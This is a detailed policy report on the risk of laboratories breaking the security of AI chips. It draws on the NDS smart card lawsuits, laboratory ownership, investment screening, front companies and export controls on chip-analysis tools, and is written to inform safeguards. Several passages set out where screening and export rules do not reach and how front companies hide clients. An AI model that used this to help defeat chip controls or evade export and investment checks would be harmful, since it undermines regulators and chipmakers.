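NDS called the claims "outrageous and baseless". In Out-Law News' *NDS calls $1 billion TV smart card cracking lawsuit baseless*, NDS's chief executive, Abe Peled, blames Canal+'s inferior technology and says that pirates had targeted Canal+ early in 1998 and succeeded without anyone's help. NDS also claimed that Canal+ was using the allegations to get a better price in merger talks. Next TV's *Canal Plus, NDS interact with legal system* reports NDS's claim that Canal+ had admitted to reverse-engineering its competitors' cards too.

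That point mattered because NDS maintained that reverse engineering was lawful and that it had never distributed the results, a defence that did not depend on denying that it broke rivals' cards. Advanced Television's *NDS denies BBC pay-TV hack claims* (2012) describes the same position ten years later.

No court decided who was right. News Corp and Telecom Italia bought Telepiu from Canal+'s indebted parent company, Vivendi, completing the deal on 30 April 2003. The parties ended all litigation between them as part of the sale, according to TVTechnology's *Canal+ litigation against NDS terminated*, and Canal+ agreed to a dismissal that barred it from bringing the same claims again. The American broadcaster DirecTV, which had also accused NDS of leaking card technology, ended its dispute while News Corp was buying 34 percent of DirecTV's parent company, TVTechnology's *NDS, DirecTV Reach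 Legal Ceasefire* reports. A rich owner can settle with its accusers by buying their businesses, which few laboratories could do on their own.

### The EchoStar verdict

EchoStar, another American satellite broadcaster, and its card supplier, NagraStar, sued NDS in 2003 for up to $2 billion, and their case did reach a jury. They made much the same accusation as Canal+, that the Haifa engineers had extracted the code from NagraStar's cards and that NDS had then leaked it.

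NDS did not contest the extraction, according to Wired. Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case* reports testimony that the Haifa engineers had reverse-engineered satellite television cards, though they insisted they had leaked nothing. It is therefore well established that the laboratory existed and worked on a competitor's product, whether or not the results were leaked.

In May 2008 the jury found NDS liable under the Communications Act, which protects satellite signals, and two sections of California's penal code. It found for NDS on the claims under the federal racketeering law and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans circumvention. The trial judge later held that NDS had also broken California's unfair competition law. In the amended final judgment, *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al*, Carter (2012) ordered NDS to pay $1,500 in statutory damages,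 $137.07 in other damages and $284.94 in restitution. EchoStar had to pay about $17.9 million towards NDS's legal fees.

Both sides claimed victory. NDS later said the case had "totally vindicated" it, which is hard to reconcile with a finding of liability on three counts and a permanent injunction. But EchoStar had blamed NDS for a wave of piracy, and the jury put EchoStar's actual loss on each count at $45.69, the price of one smart card. NDS said in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed with the US stock market regulator, that it believed the awards related to a single test of one card.

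The verdict doesn't settle whether breaking a rival's card is legal, since juries give no reasons and this one may only have found the leak unproven. The injunction is more informative. It forbids NDS to intercept EchoStar's signal in the United States, or to make or possess unauthorised decoders in California, but it doesn't order NDS to close the Haifa laboratory or to stop opening competitors' cards there.

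The accusations returned in 2012, when the BBC examined the collapse of ONdigital, a British broadcaster that used Canal+ cards. Kömmerling now said that he had headed the Haifa team that broke those cards, and that there had been "some request from the marketing department". *Smart cards vital to pay-TV companies such as ONdigital* (2012) reports that he had no doubt the leaked ONdigital codes came from his team. NDS accepted that its British security chief had funded a large pirate website and paid the man who ran it up to £60,000 a year, but called this a legitimate way to infiltrate the pirates. Globes (2012) reported that NDS told the BBC it had never authorised or condoned the posting of a competitor's code on any website.

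The NDS case shows that a company with money, one first-rate teacher and some relevant engineers can learn to attack secure chips invasively within a few years. Competitors' lawsuits against NDS centred on the alleged leaks, and the EchoStar case cost it less than $2,000 in damages and restitution. The public learned about the laboratory's work largely because of these lawsuits and the evidence its former adviser gave. If NDS had kept the extracted code to itself, the laboratory might have remained almost unknown. A data-centre company that wanted only to unlock its own chips would have no reason to publish anything.

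### What has changed since the 1990s

A new laboratory is easier to staff today. NDS recruited hackers because few other people had the skill, but evaluation laboratories now routinely train staff in these attacks.

AI processors are much harder to attack than the smart cards of the 1990s, which were simple by modern standards. Code extracted from one card was also useful against every card of the same type. That will not be true of AI processors if each has its own key. However, pay-TV companies could recover from an attack by posting new cards to their subscribers. EchoStar replaced more than 9 million cards for $93 million, or about $10 each. A chipmaker cannot replace processors in someone else's data centre so cheaply.

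The law has tightened in some respects, but most of the laws under which EchoStar won would be of little use to a maker of AI chips. The Communications Act and the Californian penal provisions protect television signals, and running a processor without a licence does not intercept a broadcast. The chipmaker would have to rely on section 1201, under which EchoStar lost, or on contracts and trade secret law.

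Governments have also become much more interested in who buys technology companies. In 2003 NDS bought MediaHighway, a set-top-box software business, from Canal+ Technologies, the card maker that had sued NDS a year earlier. The purchase needed approval from Poland's competition authority, UOKiK, which granted it under competition law in *Decyzja nr DPI 782003 z 28.11.2003* (2003). A similar deal today might also need clearance on security grounds.

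### Sponsoring university laboratories

NDS also paid for academic work. In his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Semi-invasive attacks*, Skorobogatov (2005) acknowledges that support from NDS and Hitachi for the university's TAMPER hardware security laboratory made it possible to buy some of the equipment he used. The materials science department also let him use its focused ion beam, a company gave him access to semiconductor testing equipment, and a European project supported his research.

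There is no sign that NDS chose his targets or kept any results for itself. The thesis is public and discusses defences as well as attacks, so chipmakers could learn from it too. It is normal for a company that makes security chips to sponsor such work. The acknowledgement matters here mainly because it shows that sponsorship is visible, at least when the researcher discloses it.

Modest sums may also make a difference. Skorobogatov writes that academics have very limited funding compared with industrial and government laboratories, and that this was the main reason he concentrated on cheaper methods that do not touch the chip's internal wires. A sponsor who bought better instruments for a university laboratory could expand what the laboratory was able to attempt, even without any say over its research programme.

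Screening laws apply to universities mostly when someone acquires a company or an asset. In July 2022 the British government was able to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company because British law also covers acquisitions of designs and know-how. A gift of equipment with no rights attached would probably not have triggered a review.

### Who owns the evaluation laboratories

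Several evaluation laboratories have changed owners recently, especially in the Netherlands. The Swiss testing group SGS bought Brightsight in 2021. The French inspection company Bureau Veritas took control of Secura the same year, and the American instrument maker Keysight bought Riscure in 2024. TrustCB, a Dutch certification body, now lists all three under their new owners' names.

None of these purchases appears to have led to a published security review. This is only weak evidence that no review took place, because the Dutch authorities seldom publish individual cases. The two 2021 deals also predate the current Dutch screening law. All three buyers were established companies from friendly countries and had good commercial reasons to expand into security testing, so reviewers might well have had no objections.

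A change of owner does not necessarily endanger a laboratory's licence. TrustCB's four minimum requirements are a quality system, competent staff, secure operations and a successful trial evaluation, none of which concerns ownership. The international standard for testing laboratories does treat ownership as a possible threat to impartiality, but the concern is that a laboratory might go easy on its owner's products. A laboratory whose new owner wanted to break other companies' chips could still meet the impartiality requirement as long as its evaluations were fair.

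Hostile clients have a reason to buy a laboratory rather than hire one. Skorobogatov observed in 2005 that laboratories able to afford multimillion-dollar attacks usually collaborate with chipmakers or governments, or receive money directly from them, and do no work for "untrustworthy customers". A client that these laboratories turn away can try to buy one, if the laboratory's government allows the sale.

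### How investment screening works

CFIUS, a committee of US government departments, can review any deal that gives a foreign buyer control of an American business, however small. Since 2020 it has also been able to review minority stakes in companies that work with critical technologies, if the investor gets a board seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology. Notification is usually voluntary, but it is generally mandatory if the company makes, designs or tests a critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the buyer. The President can block a deal or order the buyer to sell, even years after completion.

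The notification rule can apply to laboratories because it covers businesses that test critical technologies. The list of these technologies largely follows the export control lists, which include advanced AI chips. A Chinese company would therefore probably have to notify CFIUS before buying an American laboratory that tests those chips. It might not have to if the laboratory tested only bank cards, but CFIUS could still review the takeover.

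Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, lists 17 sensitive areas. A buyer must get approval before its share of a company in one of them rises above 25, 50 or 75 percent. The act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. Ministers can call in other deals for review up to five years afterwards, including purchases of minority shares that bring real influence over a company's policy. The areas include computing hardware and cryptographic authentication, but their definitions chiefly cover companies that develop or make products. A laboratory that only tests chips might fall outside them, unless it also handles secret government material, which would make it a critical supplier.

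The Dutch investment screening act, known as Vifo, took effect in June 2023 and also covers buyers of any nationality. For the most sensitive technologies, which include semiconductors and high-assurance security products, an investor must notify the authorities once it acquires 10 percent of the votes. The Dutch rule is therefore stricter on minority shares than the British one. The act covers an evaluation laboratory only if the laboratory's know-how counts as one of the listed technologies. The argument for coverage is stronger if the laboratory also develops its own security products.

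The European Union leaves the final decision on each deal to the member state concerned. Its 2019 screening regulation let states choose not to screen at all. The revised regulation, agreed in December 2025, requires every state to have a screening system and sets a minimum list of sectors, including semiconductors, artificial intelligence and dual-use goods. It also covers investors based in the EU if someone outside controls them. States must apply it within 18 months of its entry into force. The sector list refers to technologies and not to testing services, so states may differ on whether to include laboratories.

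### Deals that governments stopped

No public case involves a laboratory that attacks chips. The nearest comparisons are semiconductor companies, some of them small or involved in testing.

| Target | Buyer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Xcerra, US maker of chip-testing machines | Chinese state-backed fund | Abandoned in February 2018 for lack of US approval |
| Pulsic, British maker of chip design software | Hong Kong company | Blocked in August 2022 |
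| ERS Electronic, German maker of wafer-testing equipment | Chinese investor | Blocked in November 2022 |
| Newport Wafer Fab, Welsh chip factory | Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner | Ordered in November 2022 to sell 86 percent |
| Chip business of Emcore, a US company | HieFo, a US company that a Chinese citizen controls | Ordered in January 2026 to sell |

Governments intervene even in small deals. HieFo had paid only about $2.9 million for the Emcore business, probably less than a good chip laboratory would cost. The Xcerra and ERS cases suggest that governments care about testing technology as well as the chips themselves. The authorities in these countries would probably stop a Chinese buyer from acquiring a leading evaluation laboratory if they noticed the attempt.

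The authorities don't always notice in time. HieFo owned the Emcore business for about 20 months before the President ordered it to sell, and Nexperia had controlled the Newport factory for 16 months when it was ordered to sell. A forced sale takes a factory away from its owner. But in that time the buyer of an attack laboratory could have extracted a key, trained its own engineers and copied the laboratory's methods, and having to sell its shares would not undo that.

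Some reviews end in approval, as when the Dutch government used its new law in 2023 to examine Nexperia's earlier purchase of Nowi, a small chip company in Delft, and let it stand. The law came too late to apply to the 2019 purchase of Nexperia itself by Wingtech, a Chinese group. Dutch ministers instead used an emergency supply law from 1952 to intervene at Nexperia in September 2025. China responded by restricting exports of the company's chips, which alarmed European carmakers, and the ministers suspended their order in November.

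### What screening misses

Most investment screening systems cover only acquisitions, so they don't apply to a new laboratory. CFIUS has no power over a business that a foreign investor starts in the United States without buying an existing one. The revised EU regulation allows member states to screen new businesses but doesn't require it. Denmark screens them in sensitive sectors, but since 2023 only if the investor plans to invest at least 75 million kroner, about €10 million. A small laboratory could cost less than that.

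Even today, most countries' rules would not have covered the NDS laboratory, because NDS was already operating in Israel and opened another research site there without buying anything. NDS's 40 percent share of Kömmerling's consultancy might have attracted attention. Britain now requires approval for a share that size in a British company if the company's work falls in one of the 17 areas. But a regulator examining it would have seen a smart card company investing in a smart card expert, with no obvious threat to national security.

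Domestic buyers face little resistance. CFIUS cannot review an American data-centre company's purchase of an American laboratory. Britain and the Netherlands could review an equivalent domestic purchase, but their laws are meant to protect national security, and a company that wants to escape a chipmaker's licence terms is mainly a commercial problem. It would become a security problem if the chip's controls also enforced an export rule or a treaty.

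A government also has little say over a laboratory in another country. CFIUS has occasionally claimed authority over largely foreign businesses. In 2021 it opposed the sale to a Chinese fund of Magnachip, a chipmaker listed in the US with nearly all its operations in South Korea, and the parties abandoned the deal. CFIUS would have no authority over a laboratory without such American ties. China also has its own testing laboratories. TrustCB has licensed one in Beijing for the lower levels of two security schemes and provisionally licensed another there for slightly higher levels. These levels don't require testing against the hardest physical attacks, but either laboratory would give a Chinese investor trained evaluators, and only the Chinese authorities could object.

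## Working through front companies

Laboratories can turn away a client, and governments can block a buyer, only if they know who they are dealing with. A front company may hide the real client, employer or owner, as well as the destination of equipment.

A front company misleads the other party, or the authorities, about something that would probably change their decision. Most companies that act for someone else don't do this. A subsidiary usually names its parent in its accounts, and a purchasing agent may say openly that its client wants to stay anonymous, which leaves the laboratory free to ask questions or decline. Operating without a permit is a separate matter. In Taiwan, running an unregistered office for a Chinese chip firm is an offence even if everyone who deals with the office knows whose it is. Focus Taiwan's *Man indicted for running unregistered office for Chinese chip firm*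 (2026) reports that Taipei prosecutors want an 18-month sentence for a man accused of this.

### Disguised employers in Taiwan

The best-documented front companies in the chip industry are ones that hire engineers in Taiwan. Chinese companies need approval to operate there, and Taiwanese law prohibits Chinese investment in some parts of the industry, including chip design, according to Republic World's *Taiwan Targets 11 Chinese Tech Giants*. A Chinese chip designer that wants Taiwanese engineers therefore has a strong reason to hide its Chinese ownership.

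*166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards, 2026) describes an investigation by the news site Rest of World. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau told the site that it had investigated 166 technology cases over six years for concealed ties to China. Rest of World found court records for 36 of them, and all 36 ended in convictions for operating without approval. Of those 36 cases, 33 involved research or chip design. The 100% conviction rate is less meaningful than it looks, because the records don't include cases that prosecutors dropped or haven't finished.

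One of the 166 cases resembles what a chip evaluator might experience. In 2020 a designer in Hsinchu joined Blue Ocean Smart System, supposedly an American company developing an AI chip, for $120,000 a year, about twice the industry average. He handed his designs to people in Nanjing at weekly meetings, and gradually noticed that he had never spoken to an American colleague. Investigators raided the office in August 2021 and alleged that the company was a front for a Nanjing firm with almost the same name.

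Other companies allegedly deceived officials about their nationality. Gongjin, a Chinese maker of networking equipment, first tried to register openly, but the authorities refused because of its alleged military ties. Prosecutors say it then came back as a foreign investment with a Japanese representative. Reuters' *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers* reports a similar allegation against SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, whose Taiwanese subsidiary supposedly posed as a Samoan firm. The investigation behind this accusation began in December 2020 and led to searches of 34 locations in March 2025, according to heise online's *Taiwan*.

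The staff in the Novosense case may well have known whom they worked for. Focus Taiwan's *China IC firm employee indicted over illegal operations in Taiwan* (2026) reports that a sales director at Novosense, a Chinese chip designer, allegedly rented a Taipei office and hired four former Texas Instruments employees. Prosecutors say the company kept them off Taiwan's employee insurance and paid them through firms abroad. These arrangements suggest that the company knew it was breaking the law, which helps the prosecution.

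Some of the sentences have been light. In August 2025 the Hsinchu District Court fined a technology company NT$500,000 (about $16,000) for unauthorised business and gave its representative six months in prison, convertible into a fine. The company's fine was less than two months of the Blue Ocean engineer's salary. In June 2025 the New Taipei District Court had fined a company registered in the British Virgin Islands NT$200,000 and suspended its representative's three-month sentence. The defendants in both cases had confessed. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership* reports that penalties can be much heavier, with up to three years in prison and fines of nearly NT$25 million.

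Hui He, who leads research on China's chip industry at the consultancy Omdia, disputes that these companies were doing anything sinister. She told Rest of World that they hired abroad because they needed products and markets, as Western companies do in China. That may be true of many of them, since a permit conviction doesn't prove that anyone stole secrets. Whatever the motive, the cases suggest that skilled engineers will work for an employer they can't identify if the salary is good and the job is interesting, which matters to a laboratory worried about losing its staff.

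### Sophgo and the chips in Huawei's processor

US restrictions bar TSMC from making AI processors for Huawei, the Chinese technology company. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart for analysis, opened Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. In *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*, Clarke relays a report that a chip inside matched one Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered from TSMC. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo.

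If the American account is right, the orders hid the chips' destination and perhaps the real client. Sophgo said it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025) reports that the US Commerce Department nonetheless added Sophgo to the Entity List, a list of companies that cannot receive American goods or technology without a licence. The listing was an administrative decision, not a court finding. It is not publicly established how long the orders had been running or whether Sophgo knew where its chips were going.

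A year later, TechInsights also found TSMC-made silicon in several samples of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). These parts may have come from stock Huawei had built up before the cut-off. Exposing a front company can stop later deliveries, but the client keeps what it has already received.

A private reverse-engineering laboratory exposed Sophgo's orders because it could obtain and open a product that contained the evidence. A commissioned attack leaves less evidence, because an extracted key doesn't identify the laboratory that extracted it or the client.

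### Intellexa's network of companies

Intellexa is a group of companies that sold Predator, a program for spying on phones, to governments. The brand appeared in 2019, and its founder, the former Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian, used it openly. The group had companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary, North Macedonia and elsewhere, and it was hard to tell who owned each one or which of them handled a given sale or payment.

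The first important evidence came in December 2021, when Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported finding Predator on the phones of two exiled Egyptians. Journalists traced more of the network after a wiretapping scandal in Greece the following year. The US Commerce Department restricted exports to four of the companies in July 2023. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Dilian, one associate and five companies.

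Six months later, the Treasury added five more people and Aliada Group to its sanctions list. It said Aliada, a company in the British Virgin Islands, had enabled transactions worth tens of millions of dollars. A supplier that had searched the list for Aliada that spring would not have found it. Sanctions also cover companies at least half owned by listed people, but the supplier would first have to find out who owned Aliada. In December 2025 the Treasury removed three of the individuals from the list.

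Intellexa was selling a capability, not buying one, so its case is more useful for understanding how to trace owners than how a buyer might deceive a laboratory. A Beijing research institute called BIETA may be closer to what a laboratory would face. In *BIETA*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, Thorne (2025) judges that the institute is "almost certainly" affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security and likely a front for one of the ministry's own research institutes. The company based this assessment on public evidence, and no court has tested it. If it is correct, a state security service can approach foreign specialists as an ordinary technical institute.

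### What a laboratory can learn about a client

A laboratory can look up a new client in a company register, ask who owns it and check the names against sanctions lists. It can also visit the client's offices and talk to the engineers who will use the results. But registers often list only the directors, or shareholders that are themselves companies. Since March 2025, American companies have not had to report their real owners to the Treasury. In 2022, the EU's highest court struck down the rule that gave the general public access to member states' ownership registers.

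Banks have stricter duties to check on their customers than chip laboratories do. An American bank that opens an account for a company must generally identify everyone who owns 25 percent or more of it, as well as one person who controls it. The bank must also monitor the account and report suspicious transactions to the authorities without telling the customer. European banks have similar duties. No general law requires a chip laboratory to do the same. Sanctions forbid it to work for listed people, and export rules may require it to ask about the end user if it sends equipment or technical data abroad. Otherwise it can usually accept a client's description of itself, and the Swedish licence terms discussed earlier do not require it to report a suspicious client.

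A buyer may be able to get past an exporter's checks with a false signed statement. The Straits Times' *Taiwan indicts 10 for alleged resale of US chips to China* describes a group accused of posing as Taiwan's defence research institute and its affiliates to buy controlled American chips. The chips allegedly went to Hong Kong and then to China's military industry. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts 10 for smuggling US military-grade chips to China*, the orders came with written promises not to re-export the parts, and prosecutors say the distributors were deceived. Some of the accused had worked for those distributors, so they probably knew what the checks involved.

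A laboratory could avoid this mistake by contacting the supposed client at an address or telephone number it had found itself. It could also ask its bank or lawyer to investigate the owners. These checks would expose a borrowed identity more easily than a real small company with a hidden backer. Some of the Taiwanese engineers could not have found out who was funding their employer. A lawyer who has represented more than a dozen people summoned for questioning told Rest of World that some of them struggled to prove this.

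### Whether the chip gives the purpose away

A front company can hide its client's name, but it still has to tell the laboratory which chip to attack. A small consultancy that wants the key from a data-centre AI processor should arouse suspicion, even if its paperwork looks respectable. Legitimate work may look the same, though, because owners of expensive processors want to know why they fail, and firms such as TechInsights open AI chips for commercial research. The choice of chip therefore justifies questions but doesn't prove bad intent.

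American regulators adopted a similar approach after the Sophgo affair. A January 2025 rule requires chip manufacturers to presume that any chip made on an advanced process is a restricted AI processor. They can drop the presumption if, for example, an approved designer ordered the chip or a trusted packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The manufacturer then relies less on what an unknown customer says about itself. A laboratory could likewise presume that a client who orders an attack on a governed AI chip wants to defeat its controls, unless the client shows otherwise.

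The chip can also help identify its source, because the maker knows which customer bought it. If a laboratory asked the maker about a sample, it might learn that the processor should be in a data centre in another country. Laboratories owe their clients confidentiality, so the contract would have to permit the inquiry from the start. An honest client might still object, for instance because it was investigating a defect and planned to sue the maker.

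The strongest check would be the rule suggested earlier, that a laboratory should not attack these chips without the maker's written consent. If the laboratory got that consent directly from the maker, it would hardly matter who was behind the client. But chipmakers could then block research that might embarrass them, and outsiders have repeatedly found weaknesses that manufacturers had denied or missed. A certification body could decide disputed cases instead.

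### Whether fronts defeat the other safeguards

Front companies can weaken the other safeguards, because ethics policies, ownership reviews and employment restrictions mostly depend on who the client is, and a new company costs little to register. The known cases also lasted a long time. The longest allegedly involves the phone maker OnePlus. Its founder is wanted in Taiwan over an unauthorised software unit that prosecutors say recruited more than 70 engineers.

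| Alleged operation | Under way by | Publicly known action | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Ocean | 2020 | Raid, August 2021 | Over a year |
| Novosense | 2021 | Bureau names the company, August 2025 | About four years |
| Chips ordered in the defence institute's name | 2017 | Charges, September 2026 | About nine years |
| OnePlus | 2014 | Warrant revealed, November 2025 | About eleven years |

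Investigators may have known about some of these operations before they acted, so the intervals are upper estimates of how long the secrets lasted. But the table includes only operations that someone discovered. IOActive expected an attack on a simple chip to take a few weeks, and an AI chip might take many months, so either attack could finish before a similar investigation had properly begun.

A permanent laboratory is harder to hide than a single job, because more people know about it for longer. Twenty employees over three years amount to 60 person-years in which someone could talk, quit or come under suspicion for another reason, compared with two and a half for five people working for six months. The Blue Ocean engineer worked out that something was wrong, and any recruit to a disguised laboratory could do the same.

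Another Taiwanese case shows how investigating one participant can expose a plan. AsiaOne's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employee over alleged theft of trade secrets* reports that a former deputy manager allegedly conspired to set up a semiconductor materials analysis company in China and copied 21 TSMC documents. Such companies typically use electron microscopes and ion beams, so this case is the closest of the group to an attack laboratory. According to Herald Business' *Taiwan prosecutors seek 7-year prison term for ex-TSMC employee*, his partner was a Hong Kong-born man whom prosecutors had already accused of recruiting spies for the Chinese military while posing as a businessman and tourist. Investigators found leads to the former manager while looking into the partner. TSMC had separately detected the copying.

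Operating through a front is also easier to prosecute than stealing trade secrets. A senior prosecutor in Hsinchu told Rest of World that it is usually clear whether a company had the required approval, while theft of trade secrets is much harder to prove. Edwards reports that the prosecutor's office prosecutes about 70 percent of its cases of illegal Chinese operations but only about 20 percent of trade secret cases. An employer that lied about its identity may have committed an offence even if its recruits stole nothing.

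Few countries have a permit rule as broad as Taiwan's. Britain has a narrower rule. Since July 2025, it has required people to register activities they carry out there on behalf of certain foreign states, initially Russia and Iran but not China. Elsewhere, prosecutors would usually have to rely on charges of fraud, forgery or making false statements to officials.

This legal exposure matters most to a company that could have made its request openly. A data-centre operator that uses a false name weakens its claim to be examining its own property, and anyone involved could reveal the deception. A hostile state has less to lose because it can keep its officials out of reach, but the people who sign the contracts and handle the chips may be less protected. The light sentences in Taiwan probably worry the individuals more than the companies. After leaving Blue Ocean, the engineer turned down another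 offer, from a small chip firm he could find little about.

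## Export controls on tools, knowledge and services

Export controls require a licence before certain goods, software or technical information leave a country, and sometimes before a person helps a foreign client. A state could use them to restrict the instruments for an invasive attack, the written know-how, or the help of people who can carry it out. The controls can apply to an instrument even when a front company disguises who wants it, because the exporter still knows what the instrument is.

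The most relevant export control lists are the US Commerce Control List and Annex I of the EU's Regulation 2021/821. Both cover dual-use items, which have civilian and military uses, and both draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on which of these items to control. Members decide unanimously and apply the decisions through their own laws. China is not a member, but Russia is, which has made new entries hard to agree on.

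### Electron microscopes

In September 2024 the United States and several partners adopted new export controls without agreement under Wassenaar. The US rule, *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, added entry 3B903 for scanning electron microscopes designed to image chips. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum* points out that such microscopes can help to reverse-engineer a chip and recover its design.

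eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations, contains the current text of entry 3B903. A microscope falls under the entry only if it meets all seven conditions. It must place its stage to better than 30 nanometres, and use laser interferometry both to measure the stage's position and to calibrate distances within each image. It must store images of more than 200 million pixels, overlap neighbouring images by less than 5 percent, and stitch them with an overlap of less than 50 nanometres. Its accelerating voltage must exceed 21 kilovolts. Microscopes that accept the standard wafer carriers used in chip factories are exempt.

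These conditions describe a machine for photographing an entire chip. At 5 nanometres per pixel, an image of 200 million pixels covers a square about 70 micrometres wide, so one layer of an 800-square-millimetre AI processor would need around 160,000 images. Someone copying the design would need precise positioning to join them. But a client who wants only one key, as in IOActive's attack, could probably manage with a microscope that doesn't meet several of the seven conditions.

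Exporters need a licence to send a listed microscope anywhere in the world, unless an exception applies. One exception covers shipments to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews licence applications with a presumption of approval for close partners and a presumption of denial for a group of countries that includes China and Russia. It decides other applications case by case.

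The EU followed about a year later. Its new dual-use list took effect on 15 November 2025 (University of Liège, *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*). The additions include specialised electron microscopes, under entry 3B503 (Crowell & Moring, *European Commission revises dual-use list*, 2025). Some additions had not won unanimous support in the international regimes, but the EU's member states had endorsed them (University of Liège, 2025). Britain laid similar regulations before Parliament, due to take effect in December 2025.

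The EU replaced its list again on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master*, a guide to the changes from the software company AEB, mentions new lithography, deposition and cleaning equipment but not microscopes, so the microscope entry probably did not change.

Cooperation with Europe is important because European companies also supply these tools. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of the CHIPSCANNER 150 Two-HS from Germany* (2025) describes a German microscope with a laser interferometer stage, designed for chip inspection and reverse engineering. American rules can do little to restrict a machine like this unless it contains enough American parts or technology. EU member states can add items to their national control lists before the EU controls them. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) notes that other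 member states may then require licences for the same items.

### Ion beams and test benches

Focused ion beams face much lighter American controls than the listed microscopes. The table summarises the main US entries.

| Equipment | US entry | What brings it under the entry | Where exporters need a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopes for imaging chips | 3B903 | All seven conditions | Worldwide, except partners with equivalent controls |
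| Focused ion beams for chip analysis, testing or repair | 3B992 | Beam positioning to 1 micrometre or finer, or control electronics more accurate than 12 bits | A few countries, such as Iran and North Korea |
| Electron-beam or laser probes for powered chips | 3B992 | At least one of three measuring features | The same few countries |
| Equipment for defeating cryptography | 5A004 | Its designed purpose | Everywhere except Canada, with exceptions |
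| Equipment for testing security functions | 5B002 | Special design for testing controlled security products | Everywhere except Canada, with exceptions |

The ion-beam thresholds are low enough to cover almost any instrument useful for editing circuits. But anti-terrorism is the entry's only reason for control, according to the eCFR, so a supplier can generally sell one to a commercial laboratory in China without a licence. Separate rules restrict sales to Chinese military users and to companies on the Entity List, and sanctions on Russia are much broader. A stricter entry covers ion-beam equipment for making the masks used to print chip patterns, which is a different use from circuit editing.

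Governments once controlled probing equipment more strictly. Britain's 1994 control list covered electron-beam and laser systems for probing powered-up chips without touching them, under *3B Test, Inspection and Production Equipment*. The American entry still uses similar wording, but its reason for control is now among the weakest on the list.

Entry 5A004, which comes from Wassenaar, depends instead on what the equipment is for. It covers systems designed or modified to defeat cryptography to obtain keys, passwords or other protected data. Under a note to the entry, this includes defeating it "by means of reverse engineering". A bench built to extract keys from AI chips would therefore probably need a licence. The entry would not cover an ordinary ion-beam machine merely because a skilled operator could use it to get a key, since its manufacturer designed it for general chip work.

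Another part of 5A004 covers tools that bypass a device's login controls to copy its raw data. It exempts "chip-off" tools, which police forensic laboratories use to read memory chips removed from a device. The exemption applies only to that part of 5A004, so it would not cover a tool designed to break a chip's cryptography.

Test benches can also fall under 5B002, which covers measuring equipment specially designed to evaluate the security functions of controlled products. Most bank cards are exempt from the encryption controls, so a bench designed only for them seems to fall outside 5B002. Some AI processors are controlled as encryption products because of their security features, and a bench designed for one of them would be covered. A bench's legal status may therefore depend on how the chipmaker has classified the chip.

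### Tools outside the lists

A used microscope that meets all seven conditions needs an American licence, however old or cheap it is, if it is subject to US law and someone wants to ship it to another country. But many older microscopes will fail at least one condition, and general-purpose models can fall outside even the lighter American controls on test equipment. A laboratory can also avoid importing anything by using instruments that reached its country before September 2024.

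Chinese companies now make both electron microscopes and focused ion beams. Wassenaar countries cannot easily control a machine that a Chinese company builds from its own parts and sells in China. It is unclear how well these machines would work on the newest AI chips, but they do not need to match the best foreign models to read part of an older chip.

According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, the 2024 American rule also covers software that analysts use to extract a chip's layout and reconstruct its circuit from microscope images. But a laboratory that writes its own software, perhaps with an AI agent's help, does not need to import any.

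The controls on instruments therefore make it harder to copy a large modern chip in a country that depends on foreign suppliers. They do little to prevent a small, targeted attack, particularly where laboratories already rent out ion beams.

### Technical information

In export law, "technology" means controlled know-how, which can be a drawing, a set of instructions or an explanation over the phone. Emailing it abroad counts as an export.

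The American control on microscope know-how, entry 3E901, covers information for developing and producing the listed microscopes but does not mention using them. It therefore does not cover lessons in operating a microscope well, which make up much of a laboratory's tacit knowledge and are what an attacker most needs.

Export control entry 5E002 covers technology for developing, producing or using equipment that defeats cryptography or tests security functions. According to a note in the eCFR, this includes technical data from procedures used to evaluate security features covered by the same part of the control list. An evaluation laboratory's report on such features can therefore be a controlled export, even if the laboratory sends no equipment or software with it.

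An extracted key is harder to classify because it is only a number, and a client who uses it to impersonate a chip learns nothing about how to build or test chips. Under a separate American rule, anyone who knowingly provides a password or key that will give another person unauthorised access to controlled technology or software needs the same permission as for providing the technology or software itself. This rule could cover a key that decrypts controlled firmware, but probably not one that lets one machine pose as another.

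In the United States, the controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If a laboratory in Texas teaches controlled technology to a Chinese employee, this counts as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines the destination country. Foreigners with permanent residence in the United States are exempt, as are many employees of American companies under exceptions for encryption work.

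The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 rule let foreign employees who already had access to most of the newly controlled technology keep that access, including to later versions. Laboratories did not have to dismiss or reassign them immediately, but some later recruits may need a licence.

Published research is largely exempt from export controls. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its researchers that the controls do not apply to public-domain information or to fundamental research results intended for publication. This exemption would cover IOActive's published account of its RP2350 attack but not a secret commission, because research done under a client's publication restrictions does not legally count as fundamental research.

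The European exemption for unpublished work is narrower. It covers basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to understand fundamental principles rather than for a practical purpose. An experiment to find out whether a particular chip leaks its key may not qualify. But once a European team publishes its results without restriction, the information is in the public domain and anyone may send it abroad.

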